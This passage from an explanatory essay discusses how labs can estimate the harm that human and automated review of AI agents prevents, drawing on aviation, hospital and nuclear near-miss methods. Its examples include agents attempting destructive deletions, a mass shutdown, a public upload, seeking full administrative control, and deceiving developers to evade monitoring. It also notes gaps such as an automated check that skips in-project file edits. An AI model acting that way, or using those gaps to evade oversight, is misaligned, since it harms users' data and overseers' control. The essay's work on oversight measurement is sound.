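Even if the experiment would produce useful data, a lab shouldn't withhold review where a mistake could cause irreversible harm, such as leaking a customer database, or harm people who haven't agreed to the risk. Withholding review may also be illegal for systems that the European Union's AI Act classifies as high-risk.

Releasing a denied action needs more justification than skipping a review, because a person has already judged the action dangerous. A lab should do it only where it can undo the damage and has set a limit on total losses. Someone who isn't running the experiment should be able to stop it at any time. Stripe's method only partly applies here, since the loss from a fraudulent payment is usually limited to roughly its amount, while the damage from an agent's mistake may have no such limit.

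These restrictions leave some denials out of the estimate. An action with no chance of release has no weight, so the method can't estimate the harm prevented by denying it. If the 2,000 denials in the earlier example exclude 20 attempts to publish private data, the 160 averted harms exclude them too, and those 20 denials may have prevented more harm than all the others. Applying the same 8% harm rate to those 20 attempts would be a guess.

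The safest substitute for withholding review at random is silent running, in which the lab runs a new automated check alongside its reviewers and records what the check would have done, without acting on it. D'Amour explains that one can only bound such a system's value, because the outcomes of denied actions remain unknown. Suppose the silent check would have allowed 200 actions that reviewers denied. If the check replaced the reviewers, it would let through between 0 and 200 harmful actions that they now stop. The lab could narrow that range by replaying a random sample of the 200.

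A lab can also run its human review silently on low-risk work. Reviewers record which actions they would deny, but the agent continues and the lab sees what happens. Reviewers must still be able to stop anything serious, and they may read less carefully if they know that most of their decisions have no effect.

In a staggered introduction, every team eventually gets review, but in a random order, and the teams still waiting serve as the comparison. Suppose incidents fall from 10 a month to 6 in the teams that start first, and from 10 to 9 in those still waiting. Review then prevented about 3 incidents a month, since incidents would have fallen by 1 without it. People know whether their team has review yet, so this estimate includes any deterrent effect. Anthropic introduced auto mode in stages, making it the default on its individual and Team plans while Enterprise customers still had to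 opt in. Anthropic could compare how harm changed in the two groups, but large companies differ from individual users in many ways, so a random order would have given better evidence.

The lab can instead vary the intensity of review, so that every action gets at least the usual check. For a random half of requests, it might add a second reviewer or show the reviewer an automated recommendation. Policies sometimes create such variation by accident. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, so a recommendation alone can change what a reviewer does.

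Varying the intensity of review measures what extra review adds, which may be very different from what the first reviewer adds. If a second reviewer prevents almost nothing, the first may be catching nearly everything, or both may be approving requests without reading them. Planted tests can distinguish these cases. On low-risk work, the lab can also review 100%, 50% or 10% of sessions, chosen at random, and measure how harm rises as review declines. For actions that could do irreversible harm, it has to keep full review and rely on indirect evidence.

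## How should near misses be reported so that they can be counted?

Near-miss reports are indirect evidence that a lab can collect even about actions it would never allow in an experiment. They come from real work and are easy to gather, but the term "near miss" covers very different events. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines it broadly enough to include a case where a reviewer refuses to let an agent delete a database, one where software blocks the deletion, and one where the deletion goes ahead but nobody needed the data.

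### Catches, blocks and lucky escapes

A lab that wants to know what its reviewers prevent should count these events separately. In a catch, a person stops the dangerous action. In an automated block, software stops it. In a lucky escape, the action goes ahead and does no harm. Here are invented counts for two quarters:

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Catches | 40 | 20 |
| Automated blocks | 50 | 50 |
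| Lucky escapes | 10 | 30 |
| All near misses | 100 | 100 |

The total is the same, but in the second quarter reviewers caught half as many dangerous actions and three times as many got through.

The counts also belong in different parts of the formula for averted harm. The count of catches gives N × q × c. Lucky escapes help estimate h, the chance that a dangerous action does harm. If 12 dangerous actions got past every safeguard and 2 of them did damage, h for missed actions is about 17%. Lucky escapes also need their own count because people tend to read them as proof of safety. Blocks are the least useful count for measuring reviewers, because nobody knows whether a reviewer would have refused the same action.

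Automated systems blocked the actions in all three incidents that Anthropic described in August 2026 (the public upload, the mass shutdown and the request for full administrative control), so these incidents aren't evidence of what human reviewers catch. People were involved only afterwards. For example, auto mode blocked the public upload and then asked the user what to do next.

The incidents also differ in how close they came to harm. The shutdown would have destroyed work as soon as it ran, whereas the agent with administrative control would still have had to misuse that control. Counting them as three prevented incidents gives them equal weight.

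### How aviation gets people to report

Software can record catches and blocks as they happen, but a lab often learns of a lucky escape only if somebody admits to it. Aviation has the best-known system for encouraging people to do so. NASA traces the system to December 1974, when TWA flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had nearly done the same in October, but according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, United shared the warning only within the company.

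The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme in May 1975. A year later, it handed the programme to NASA, which has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) ever since. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all send in reports. Each of the system's main features removes a reason not to report or makes the reports more useful.

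**Someone other than the regulator receives the reports.** A pilot who reports a mistake to the FAA gives evidence to the agency that can suspend their licence. NASA, which receives the reports, can't suspend licences and has no stake in making the FAA or an airline look good. But it also can't fix the problems reported to it. It can only alert those who can, which it had done 7,436 times by the end of 2023.

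Reports to NASA are confidential rather than anonymous, so its analysts can phone the reporter to clarify what happened. They then return the part of the form that identifies the reporter, who can use it as proof of having reported.

Pilots who report events get limited immunity. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend their certificate if they reported the event within 10 days and had no violation in the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or a lack of competence. The deadline encourages pilots to report before they know whether anybody noticed.

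NASA analysts remove the names of people and companies from a report before adding it to the public database, and they destroy the original. Other airlines can then learn from a mistake without knowing who made it.

The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. But copying its design doesn't guarantee the same response. Wei and Heim report that only 23 of 800 railway companies joined a similar scheme that NASA also runs for American railways. They doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI, where developers compete fiercely, are reluctant to share technical details, and have almost no unions to help run a scheme.

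A lab can still borrow the design for its own staff. An engineer who approved a dangerous command that did no harm could report it to a safety team outside their management chain, and the lab could promise not to discipline engineers for honest mistakes. This would help the lab learn about lucky escapes more than about catches, because a reviewer who stopped a dangerous action has made no mistake to be disciplined for. It may also be hard to keep reporters' identities secret, since colleagues in a team of three reviewers can often guess who wrote an unsigned report.

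### Why the number of reports is not a rate

Reports to the ASRS fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the airline fleet. Flying hadn't suddenly become 39% safer. Dividing by the number of flights would correct for that, but the count would still depend on how willing people are to report:

**reports = amount of work × near misses per unit of work × share reported**

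The number of reports can rise for several reasons. As'ad (2026) writes in *Near Miss Reporting and Organizational Learning in Health Care* that hospital leaders therefore can't tell whether more reports mean that safety is getting worse or that staff are reporting more.

Few organisations know what share of events their staff report, but the inspector general of the US health department has measured something close to it. Investigators had identified harm to Medicare patients discharged in October 2018, and they checked whether the hospitals' own systems contained the same events. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that 49% of the 266 harm events were missing, and that investigators couldn't tell whether another 16% had been recorded. For 46% of the missing events, staff hadn't thought the patient was harmed. HHS OIG's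 *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* reports that events were often missing because the hospital defined harm narrowly.

These patients had actually been harmed, so hospitals probably miss an even larger share of near misses, which leave no injury to explain. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting*, surveyed 2,200 operating-room nurses at a Chinese hospital with two campuses. In the previous year, 1,551 of them had seen at least one near miss, but only 31% of those had formally reported any. The share of events reported may be lower still, since a nurse who saw ten and reported one counts as having reported. Nurses who found the reporting system easy to use and worth using were more likely to report. Their willingness to speak up made no clear difference once the researchers accounted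 for how they viewed the system. A survey can't establish cause, especially as nurses who had reported before would know the system better, but a lab could reasonably try shortening its reporting form before it campaigns for staff to speak up.

Better reporting can make safety look worse. TechTarget notes that hospitals missed 86% of events in the inspector general's 2012 report, compared with 49% in the recent one. Allowing for the unclear cases, the share they recorded rose from 14% to between 35% and 51%. If actual harm had stayed the same, recorded harm would have risen to between 2.5 and 3.6 times its earlier level.

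The effect can be much larger for near misses. Many hospitals now log "good catches" and praise or reward the staff who make them. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* describes a pilot on two nursing units that encouraged reports and told nurses what came of them. Weekly reports rose from 4 to 10, and the share that described near misses rose from 6.25% to 47%. Reported near misses therefore rose about 19-fold, from about one a month to nearly five a week. The units can't have become 19 times as dangerous, so nearly all of the increase must have come from reporting. The pilot succeeded in getting nurses to report more, but an estimate of the harm they prevented based on these reports would also have risen 19-fold.

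Counts are even less reliable when someone uses them to judge performance. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) examined England's national reporting system while government regulators were using its data to assess hospitals. If a regulator treats many reports as a bad sign, hospitals have a reason to report less.

A lab can correct for underreporting by measuring the share of lucky escapes that staff report. Suppose a random audit of approved actions finds 40 lucky escapes, and staff had already reported 12 of them. Staff report about 30%, so 60 reports would suggest about 200 lucky escapes. The lab has to repeat the audit whenever it changes the reporting form, the rewards for reporting or the definition of a lucky escape.

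### Counting without asking anyone

Automatic capture does not depend on people's willingness to report. In flight-data monitoring, airlines download data from aircraft recorders, and software picks out events such as a warning from the collision-avoidance system, whether or not the pilots report them. Regulators can do something similar with radar tracks.

Automatic and voluntary counts can differ enormously. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter collided with an airliner that was about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on both aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, later gathered every record it could find of earlier close calls. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) gives these figures for airplanes and helicopters near the airport:

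| Source | Period | Events | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports through their airlines | 2020–2024 | 85 | 18 |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | 2011–2023 | 26 | 2 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | 2013–2024 | 90 | 8 |
| Reports to NASA's system | 1988–2024 | 33 | 0.9 |
| Army near-miss reports | 2019–2025 | 0 | 0 |
| Radar: within 500 feet, on two helicopter routes | 2018–2025 | 348 | 67 |
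| Radar: within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 2021–2024 | 15,214 | 4,681 |

Many of the 15,000 encounters were probably routine rather than near misses that people failed to report, since pilots near the airport often kept apart by watching each other, which the rules allowed. If the threshold is 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically, only 85 encounters remain, so the count changes by a factor of about 180 depending on the definition of "close". A fairer comparison is between the 67 encounters a year within 500 feet and the 18 reports a year from pilots. It suggests that pilots reported roughly a quarter of the closest encounters, although the periods and definitions don't quite match.

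The Army's zero is the most misleading number in the table. The Army unit that flew these routes had no system for detecting near collisions or flights above the altitude limit, and its pilots had filed no hazard reports of any kind in the year before the crash. Yet radar data show that 49% of helicopter flights exceeded the altitude limit at some point on the stretch of route where the collision happened.

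Automatic recording can also miss dangerous encounters. An airliner's collision-avoidance system tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close, but it doesn't give these instructions below about 900 feet, and the collision near Reagan happened at roughly 300 feet. Reagan had 13.9 of these instructions per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationwide, so it looked safer than average. The system gives milder warnings at lower altitudes, but about half of the airliners using the airport didn't record them.

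Logs of agents' actions can also leave out some kinds of near miss. Anthropic's automated check skips file edits inside a project, so it never records near misses that involve only those edits. A lab that compares teams by how many actions the check blocks could conclude that the safest team is the one whose agents do most of their damage through such edits.

### When people record near misses and nothing changes

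The FAA had most of the data in that table before the crash. One of its systems automatically flagged 874 risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Staff reviewed them, mainly to see whether anyone had broken a rule, and classed none of them as near collisions. A former control tower staff member told investigators that management often discouraged reports because they made the tower "look bad".

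Some controllers at the airport had understood the danger. They formed a working group after a helicopter and an airliner nearly collided in 2013, in about the same place as the later crash. The helicopter route there left as little as 75 feet between a helicopter at its highest permitted altitude and an airliner landing on one of the runways. The group proposed moving or removing that stretch of the route, but the FAA did neither. It also refused the group's request to mark dangerous spots on pilots' charts, because it used such marks only for hazards on the ground.

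The controllers had identified the spot years before the crash, so the danger was recognizable without hindsight. The FAA was collecting data on millions of flights, and investigators who know where a crash happened can always find warnings that pointed to it. The NTSB's finding of probable cause included the FAA's failure to review available data and act on recommendations.

Near misses should be reported to the people who can prevent another one. Helicopter operators mostly didn't know that their aircraft had set off collision warnings in airliners. When investigators told one operator, it changed its procedures. The NTSB therefore recommended that the FAA promptly notify everyone involved in such an event. It also recommended an objective definition of a close encounter and a public database of them. In a lab, the reviewer who catches an agent's action usually can't remove the cause, so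 the people to notify include the user who gave the agent its task, the team that set its permissions and the owner of the system it nearly damaged.

### Scoring how close an event came to disaster

A count gives the same weight to a catch that prevented a minor nuisance and one that prevented a catastrophe. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a method that avoids this problem. Since 1979, it has examined events at nuclear plants and estimated the probability that each serious one would have led to core damage, meaning severe damage to the reactor's fuel.

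The calculation starts from what actually went wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant loses its outside electricity supply and one of its two backup generators fails to start. The analyst treats both failures as certain, since they happened. The second generator worked on the day, but the analyst gives it its ordinary chance of failing, say 2%. If it had failed, staff would have had a 5% chance of not restoring power in time. The conditional probability of core damage is then

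**0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000**

The Commission calls an event a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. For lasting faults, it calculates how much they raised the probability. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. Nobody was hurt, and a count would have recorded one near miss. The Commission's score was about 6 in 1,000, which made the event one of the most serious in decades.

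A lab can score a stopped agent action in much the same way. Suppose a user asks an agent to clear out last month's test data, the agent tries to delete a live table of customer records, and a reviewer refuses. The lab then works out what would have happened after an approval:

- The lab shows its automated check the same command ten times, and the check allows it twice. The chance that the check would have let it through is about 20%.
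- The agent's account had permission to delete the table, so that safeguard would certainly have failed.
- In practice drills, staff fail to restore such a table from backup 10% of the time.

The probability of permanent loss is 0.2 × 1 × 0.1 = 2%. If a permanent loss would create 2,000 hours of work, the expected harm from it is 40 hours. There is also an 18% chance that the deletion would have gone ahead and the backup would have worked. That would require 10 hours of work, which adds 1.8 hours to the expected harm. The catch therefore averted about 42 hours of expected work.

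The nuclear score differs slightly because it also includes the usual chance of failure for each safeguard that worked. If the reviewer misses 60% of such commands, the nuclear method would multiply the 2% by 0.6 to get 1.2%. A lab should use the 1.2% to judge how dangerous its whole set-up is, and the 2% to judge what the reviewer prevented.

These scores can be added up, unlike counts. A thousand catches that each had a one in 100,000 chance of ending in a permanent loss prevented 0.01 losses on average, half as much as this single catch. The scoring also works for actions that a lab can't fully replay, as long as the lab can say which safeguards remained.

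The result is only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate it, and a lab has much less information for estimating them than the nuclear regulator, which has a detailed model of every plant and decades of data on how often pumps, valves and generators fail. Two out of ten runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%, and that uncertainty alone means the 42 hours could be anywhere from 6 to 117. Safeguards can also fail together, so the 10% is far too low if the same account could have deleted the backups. A lab should record a range for each probability and the reason for it, so that someone can correct the score later.

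### What frameworks and laws ask for

Wei and Heim studied reporting systems in nine industries and drew up a framework of seven choices that anyone designing a reporting system for AI has to make. The last column applies the framework to a lab that wants to learn from its own near misses.

| Choice | Main options | For a lab's own near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning or accountability | Learning |
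| Who reports, and to whom | Users, staff, companies, outsiders, government | Reviewers and users, to a team outside their management |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety and security, with separate labels |
| How far the risk developed | Hazard, exposed hazard, near miss or harm | Near misses, split into catches, blocks and lucky escapes |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Automatic for catches and blocks, voluntary for lucky escapes |
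| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What happens afterwards | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Sharing with everyone who can remove the cause |

The first choice, whether reports are for learning or for accountability, affects most of the others. Wei and Heim found that few systems serve both purposes, because people who expect a penalty will not volunteer information. A lab that also wants to hold reviewers accountable for negligence should use a separate process.

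The OECD's common reporting framework, from February 2025, lists 29 criteria for describing an AI incident so that governments and databases can compare reports. The OECD uses "hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to harm but hasn't. A catch, a block and a lucky escape could all be reported as hazards, so a lab that uses the OECD's categories should add a field for what stopped the harm.

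Neither the EU nor California requires companies to report ordinary near misses. Under the EU's AI Act, a serious incident is one that has led to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report such incidents since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. Providers of high-risk systems will have a similar duty, but in 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models mentions near misses only as background that a company should include when it reports a related serious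 incident.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of frontier models (the largest and most capable ones) to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most of the incidents the law lists involve actual injury, death or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Developers must report this even if nobody was hurt.

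The agent's attempt to delete the customer table would therefore not be reportable in either place. If the agent had hidden the attempt from its monitors, the incident might be reportable in California, depending on what counts as a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The developer makes that judgment first, and vague thresholds have caused trouble before. Wei and Heim describe how American carmakers, under unclear rules on reporting defects, denied that certain problems were safety-related. One of them later recalled vehicles for the same problems the regulator had identified.

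A clear duty to report doesn't guarantee reports either. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found 15 harm events that hospitals had recorded internally and were required to report to outside authorities. The hospitals reported five of them. A lab's own records will be far more useful for measuring what reviewers prevent than anything it sends to a regulator.

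### A record for one catch

The following record continues the customer table example. Software can fill in the first five fields when the reviewer refuses the action, and people add the others later.

| Field | Example entry | What could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Event | One deletion, attempted three times | Counting each attempt as a separate catch |
| User's request | "Clear out last month's test data" | Leaving it out, so that nobody can tell whether the user wanted the action |
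| Proposed action | The full command and any script it runs | A summary written afterwards that makes the danger sound obvious |
| What stopped it | The reviewer, before the automated check ran | Two teams each claiming the credit |
| Screen and response time | The command and the table's name; 14 seconds | Waiting before clicking, to appear careful |
| Reviewer's reason | The table holds live customer data | Giving a safety reason for a refusal that was about something else |
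| Second opinion | Two people who didn't know the decision called the action dangerous | Choosing people who depend on the review team |
| What the agent did next | Deleted the test table instead | Closing the record before the agent tries again |
| Remaining safeguards | Check allowed it in 2 of 10 runs; backups failed in 10% of drills | Pessimistic figures from the review team, optimistic ones from whoever sells the check |
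| Severity | 10 hours if the backup works, 2,000 if not | Recording only the worst case |
| Repair | Agents can no longer delete live tables; the database team made the change | Writing "reminded staff" and changing nothing |

Filling in the whole record might take half an hour, which is too long for every refusal. The lab can instead take a random sample of refusals, complete the record only for the dangerous ones, and scale up the results. It still needs the number of actions reviewers saw and the number of false alarms.

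Rewards are the hardest part to get right. If a lab pays or praises reviewers for each catch, reviewers can raise their scores by refusing more harmless actions and describing them as dangerous. They would also lose future catches by fixing the cause, such as a faulty permission. If managers instead count every near miss against the team, people will stop recording them, as happened in the control tower. A lab could avoid both problems by rewarding staff for lasting repairs, whether prompted by a catch, a block or a lucky escape, and by having someone outside the review team assign the scores.

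## What does resilience engineering add?

People also prevent harm before a reviewer has anything to refuse. An engineer who gives an agent a copy of a database instead of the live one may have prevented a disaster, but that choice won't appear in any log of denials, blocks or near misses. Resilience engineering is a branch of safety research that studies this kind of ordinary, successful work in places such as cockpits, control towers, hospitals and power plants.

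### Reliability as a "dynamic non-event"

Karl Weick, who studied how organisations avoid failure, described reliability as a "dynamic non-event" in a 1987 article. In *Individual and Collective Mindfulness*, James Reason explains that reliability is dynamic because people keep making small adjustments that hold a process within acceptable limits, and a non-event because safe outcomes attract little attention. According to PSNet's summary of the article, *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability* (2019), Weick wanted organisations to praise reliability rather than promote people for resolving crises, as some firms did.

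Reason gives two examples from heart operations on newborns. In one, a nurse counted the swabs and found one missing, but the surgeon ignored several warnings. The nurse then refused to hand over any more instruments, so the surgeon had to look for the swab, which was pressing on a coronary artery. In the other, a scan before the operation showed a rare arrangement of arteries that the surgeon had never repaired successfully. The surgeon asked a colleague with a better record to operate, and the operation went well.

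A log of interventions would include the nurse's refusal but not the surgeon's referral, though either may have saved a life. In the formula for averted harm, the refusal is a catch, while the referral is more like the prevention in B because the dangerous operation never began.

Reason also argues that when managers try to make work safer by making it more uniform, with strict procedures and automation, they can stop people from making the adjustments that keep an imperfect system safe. For example, a lab that makes its reviewers answer every prompt within 30 seconds may get more consistent decisions, but they won't have time to ask the owner of a database whether it is still in use.

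### Safety-I and Safety-II

*From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) contrasts two definitions of safety. In Safety-I, a system is safe when as few things as possible go wrong, so people investigate failures and then remove the causes or add barriers. In Safety-II, a system is safe when as many things as possible go right, under both expected and unexpected conditions. On this view, things go right because people adjust their work to the situation. The same kinds of adjustment occasionally combine to cause an accident, so an investigator should first find out how the job usually succeeds.

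This requires knowing how people actually do the job, which may differ from the written procedure. Holbrook and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 American airports, in which only 12.4% fully followed the published arrival route, meaning they stayed within one mile of it on either side and within 300 feet of the required altitudes. The other flights weren't necessarily less safe, since some crews may have been avoiding storms. Similarly, a lab whose policy says that reviewers read every command could be wrong about what its reviewers actually do.

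Hollnagel divides resilient performance into four abilities: anticipating (knowing what to expect), monitoring (knowing what to look for), responding (knowing what to do), and learning (knowing what has happened and taking the right lesson from it). A reviewer who only answers permission prompts is mostly responding, but much of what an experienced engineer does to keep an agent out of trouble is anticipating, monitoring, or learning.

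### How researchers observe work that goes well

Airlines have long put trained observers on ordinary flights. In Line Operations Safety Audits, the observers record threats, the crew's errors, and how the crew recovers from them. Air traffic controllers have a similar survey. Holbrook and colleagues found that these audits have detailed codes for what goes wrong, but observers record what the crew did well only in free text, which is hard to count. The audits also start from a threat or an error, so they can miss what a crew did to prevent a threat from arising.

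Air traffic services in Britain and Ireland have tried to fill this gap with a Day-to-Day Safety Survey, in which observers look for good habits in five areas, including how controllers scan their displays and listen to pilots. American Airlines has since started its own programme of observing ordinary flights. Such programmes can show which habits are common, but to show that a habit prevents accidents, an airline would also need to compare crews that have it with similar crews that don't.

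A second tool is the Resilience Analysis Grid, a set of questions about each of the four abilities. A lab might ask whether its staff know which systems an agent could damage today, who would notice if it did, how long a restore from backup takes, and what the team changed after its last close call. The answers describe what an organisation should be able to do, but they don't show what it has prevented, and a backup plan that looks excellent on paper could still fail the first time anyone uses it.

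The other two tools are interviews about routine work and searches of recorded data for signs that somebody corrected a problem early. Holbrook and colleagues tried both in NASA's 2019 study.

### What pilots and controllers said

The researchers interviewed 21 airline pilots between flights and asked each to describe a specific unexpected event during routine work. They also interviewed and held group discussions with 12 control tower staff, who averaged 33 years of experience.

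Many of the pilots' examples would not appear in an accident database. The pilots described working out whether they had enough time for a manoeuvre, listening to other crews on the radio, slowing down for the aircraft ahead, and passing on a warning after hitting a bird. The warning took effort and did not help the crew that sent it, but the next crew could act on it. Holbrook and colleagues point out that pilots rely heavily on experience for such decisions and that nobody systematically collects this experience.

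Ten of the 12 controllers estimated that they showed resilient performance at least once in every session at their position, and they work several sessions a day. This figure deserves little weight because the controllers had just heard a presentation on resilience engineering, and few people would then say that they rarely show resilience. The result suggests that controllers recognised the idea in their own work, but it doesn't measure how often they prevented a problem.

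Their answers about reporting are more useful. All 12 had filed incident reports, but none said they had described in detail what they did well. They said coping with disturbances was "their job". They thought controllers would hesitate to report a success unless it was extraordinary, such as talking a novice pilot down through cloud.

The forms also record responses in less detail than problems. The database of NASA's reporting system had 17 categories for the main problem in an event but only four for what controllers did about it. The controllers suggested 16 more, including correcting a pilot who had repeated an instruction wrongly and checking what a pilot intended to do.

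A lab should expect the same from its reviewers. A reviewer who notices that a command names the wrong server and corrects it before approving will probably regard this as normal work and never file a near-miss report. A campaign for more reports may therefore produce more reports of dramatic refusals but still miss most of the skill in routine work.

### Searching flight data for early corrections

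Holbrook and colleagues then looked for two of the pilots' strategies in recorded flight data. The first was acting before a margin runs out. They took 500 flights that were going too fast at 1,000 feet on the way down, which is one sign of an unstable approach, and 500 that weren't. They trained a neural network to score each moment of a flight by how strongly it predicted excessive speed later.

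In the interesting flights, the score rose and then fell, and the aircraft reached 1,000 feet at an acceptable speed. In one, the crew had selected an unusually high speed, and the score dropped sharply after they selected a lower one. In another, the aircraft was descending unusually fast. The pilot slowed the descent, the speed stopped rising, and the score fell.

These look like real corrections, and neither crew would have had an incident to report. But the recorder can't show why the pilots acted, or whether a controller had asked them to. The researchers therefore recommend combining recorder data with interviews.

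The score also shouldn't be read as the chance that a flight would have gone wrong, because half of the flights in the sample had the speed problem, presumably far more than in ordinary flying. A well-calibrated score of 0.9 in the sample means odds of 9 to 1. If only 1% of ordinary flights have the problem, the same score there means odds of 9 to 99, or a chance of about 8%. A lab would exaggerate in the same way if it trained software on equal numbers of harmful and harmless agent sessions, then counted an averted harm every time a high score fell. For the flights, even a correct count would measure only averted speeding, and most aircraft that come in too fast don't crash.

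The second search was for how pilots manage competing tasks. Before takeoff, pilots must check that the rudder and other control surfaces move fully, but they can choose when. In 980 departures from Barcelona, no crew made the check before starting to taxi, and 49% made it at the same turn, onto the taxiway beside the runway. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that by then crews could see the queue and no longer had to find their way. The data show a habit that no procedure requires, but they don't show whether it makes flying safer.

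A lab could run similar searches on its agent logs to look for precautions that don't appear in a count of denials. It might find that experienced engineers take a backup shortly before letting an agent change a database, or that they switch to manual approval whenever the agent starts working on a live system.

### Where the figure of 157,000 comes from

The best-known number from this research is an estimate that pilots intervene more than 157,000 times for each accident to which human error contributes. Holbrook (2019), in *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, set out the inputs as a thought experiment. From 2007 to 2016, the world's commercial jets made 244 million departures and had 388 accidents, or one accident per 629,000 flights. Pilots deal with an aircraft malfunction on about 20% of normal flights, and analysts find human error in up to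 80% of accidents. The ratio is therefore

**629,000 × 0.20 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 157,000**

Pilots managed malfunctions on about 48.8 million flights, and human error contributed to about 310 accidents. Estimates of the share of accidents involving human error range from 70% to 80%. Using 70% would raise the ratio of these flights to these accidents to about 180,000 to 1.

In NASA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article for a pilots' union magazine, the research team wrote that pilots had "intervened to keep flights safe" this many times. Readers could easily take this to mean that pilots prevent 157,000 accidents for each one they help to cause. The calculation doesn't support that, because it leaves out h, the chance that a malfunction would have led to an accident if the crew had not dealt with it. A failed sensor with a working spare is a malfunction, and so is an engine fire. The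 number of accidents averted depends almost entirely on the value of h:

| Chance that a managed malfunction would otherwise have caused an accident | Accidents averted in ten years | Averted for each accident involving human error |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 48.8 million | 157,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 48,800 | 157 |
| 1 in 157,000 | 310 | 1 |
| 1 in 1 million | 49 | 0.16 |

The 157,000 is a break-even point. If more than one malfunction in 157,000 would have ended in an accident without the crew, then pilots prevented more accidents by managing malfunctions than human error contributed to. It is hard to believe that the true share is lower than that, given that some malfunctions are engine failures. The figures are therefore a good reason to reject the argument that pilots make flying less safe because they appear in most accident reports, but they don't show how large the benefit is. Interventions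 can be very common and seldom decisive. When Waymo replayed its takeovers, for example, more than 99.9% ended without a contact.

The comparison is also lopsided because it counts every flight on which a crew handled a malfunction, including the easy cases, but counts human errors only when an accident followed. Pilots make many harmless errors, and counting them would shrink the ratio. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out everything pilots do about weather and traffic, and including that work would increase the ratio. "Human error" can also include mistakes by mechanics and controllers, so the two sides don't describe the same people.

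Even a good estimate of h would depend on the alternative to the crew. If a company replaced pilots with automation, it would need to know how many of the malfunctions the automation could handle.

A lab could get an equally impressive ratio by dividing its denials by its harmful approvals, even if every denial was a false alarm.

### The case against Safety-II

Two critiques from 2020 attack the theory behind this research. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020), an engineer with 40 years in the field, argues that Safety-I is a straw man. Hollnagel's 2014 book on the subject describes engineers as people who think they can foresee everything, treat human beings as machine parts, and mostly react to accidents. Leveson says she has never met such an engineer. By her account, engineers talk constantly about "unknown unknowns" and put far more effort into designing systems that work than into investigating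 failures.

Leveson also objects that "goes right" has no clear meaning. A factory can raise its output while its workers develop repetitive strain injuries. A flight can arrive on time after coming within seconds of a collision. So more success doesn't show more safety unless someone has first defined the losses to avoid and the hazards, or dangerous states, that can lead to them.

Hollnagel and colleagues write that the more things go right, the safer a system is, and that this makes it possible to show that safety work has succeeded. Counting what goes right fails badly as a measure for AI agents. If 9,990 of 10,000 approved actions do no harm, a lab can count 9,990 successes, but if its agents rarely propose anything dangerous, it would get much the same count from reviewers who read nothing.

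This objection mostly doesn't apply to NASA's search for early corrections, because the researchers first defined a hazard, excessive speed at 1,000 feet, and then looked at flights that had been heading towards it. A lab can also start by defining a hazard, such as an agent with write access to a live customer database, and then look for sessions in which somebody removed that access in time.

Leveson also argues that engineers learn mostly from failure. When a bridge collapses, they learn that some assumption was wrong, which they may not discover while it stands. In Leveson's everyday example, her husband always fills the car's tank before coming home, so she assumes the tank is full and stops checking the fuel gauge. One day he doesn't fill it, and the car runs out of fuel far from a petrol station.

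Reviewers who approve hundreds of harmless commands can learn the wrong lesson in the same way. But the example also supports Safety-II, because success misleads people when they haven't examined it. Someone who had asked why the tank was always full would have discovered, without running out of fuel, that it depended entirely on one person.

Hollnagel and Leveson also disagree about incident databases. Hollnagel has suggested that a Safety-II approach would reduce the need for large ones. Leveson replies that losing aviation's voluntary reports would be dangerous. She says they have exposed patterns of error caused by poor design and led to changes in cockpits. Her argument seems right for deciding what to repair, but incidents alone can't give a catch rate.

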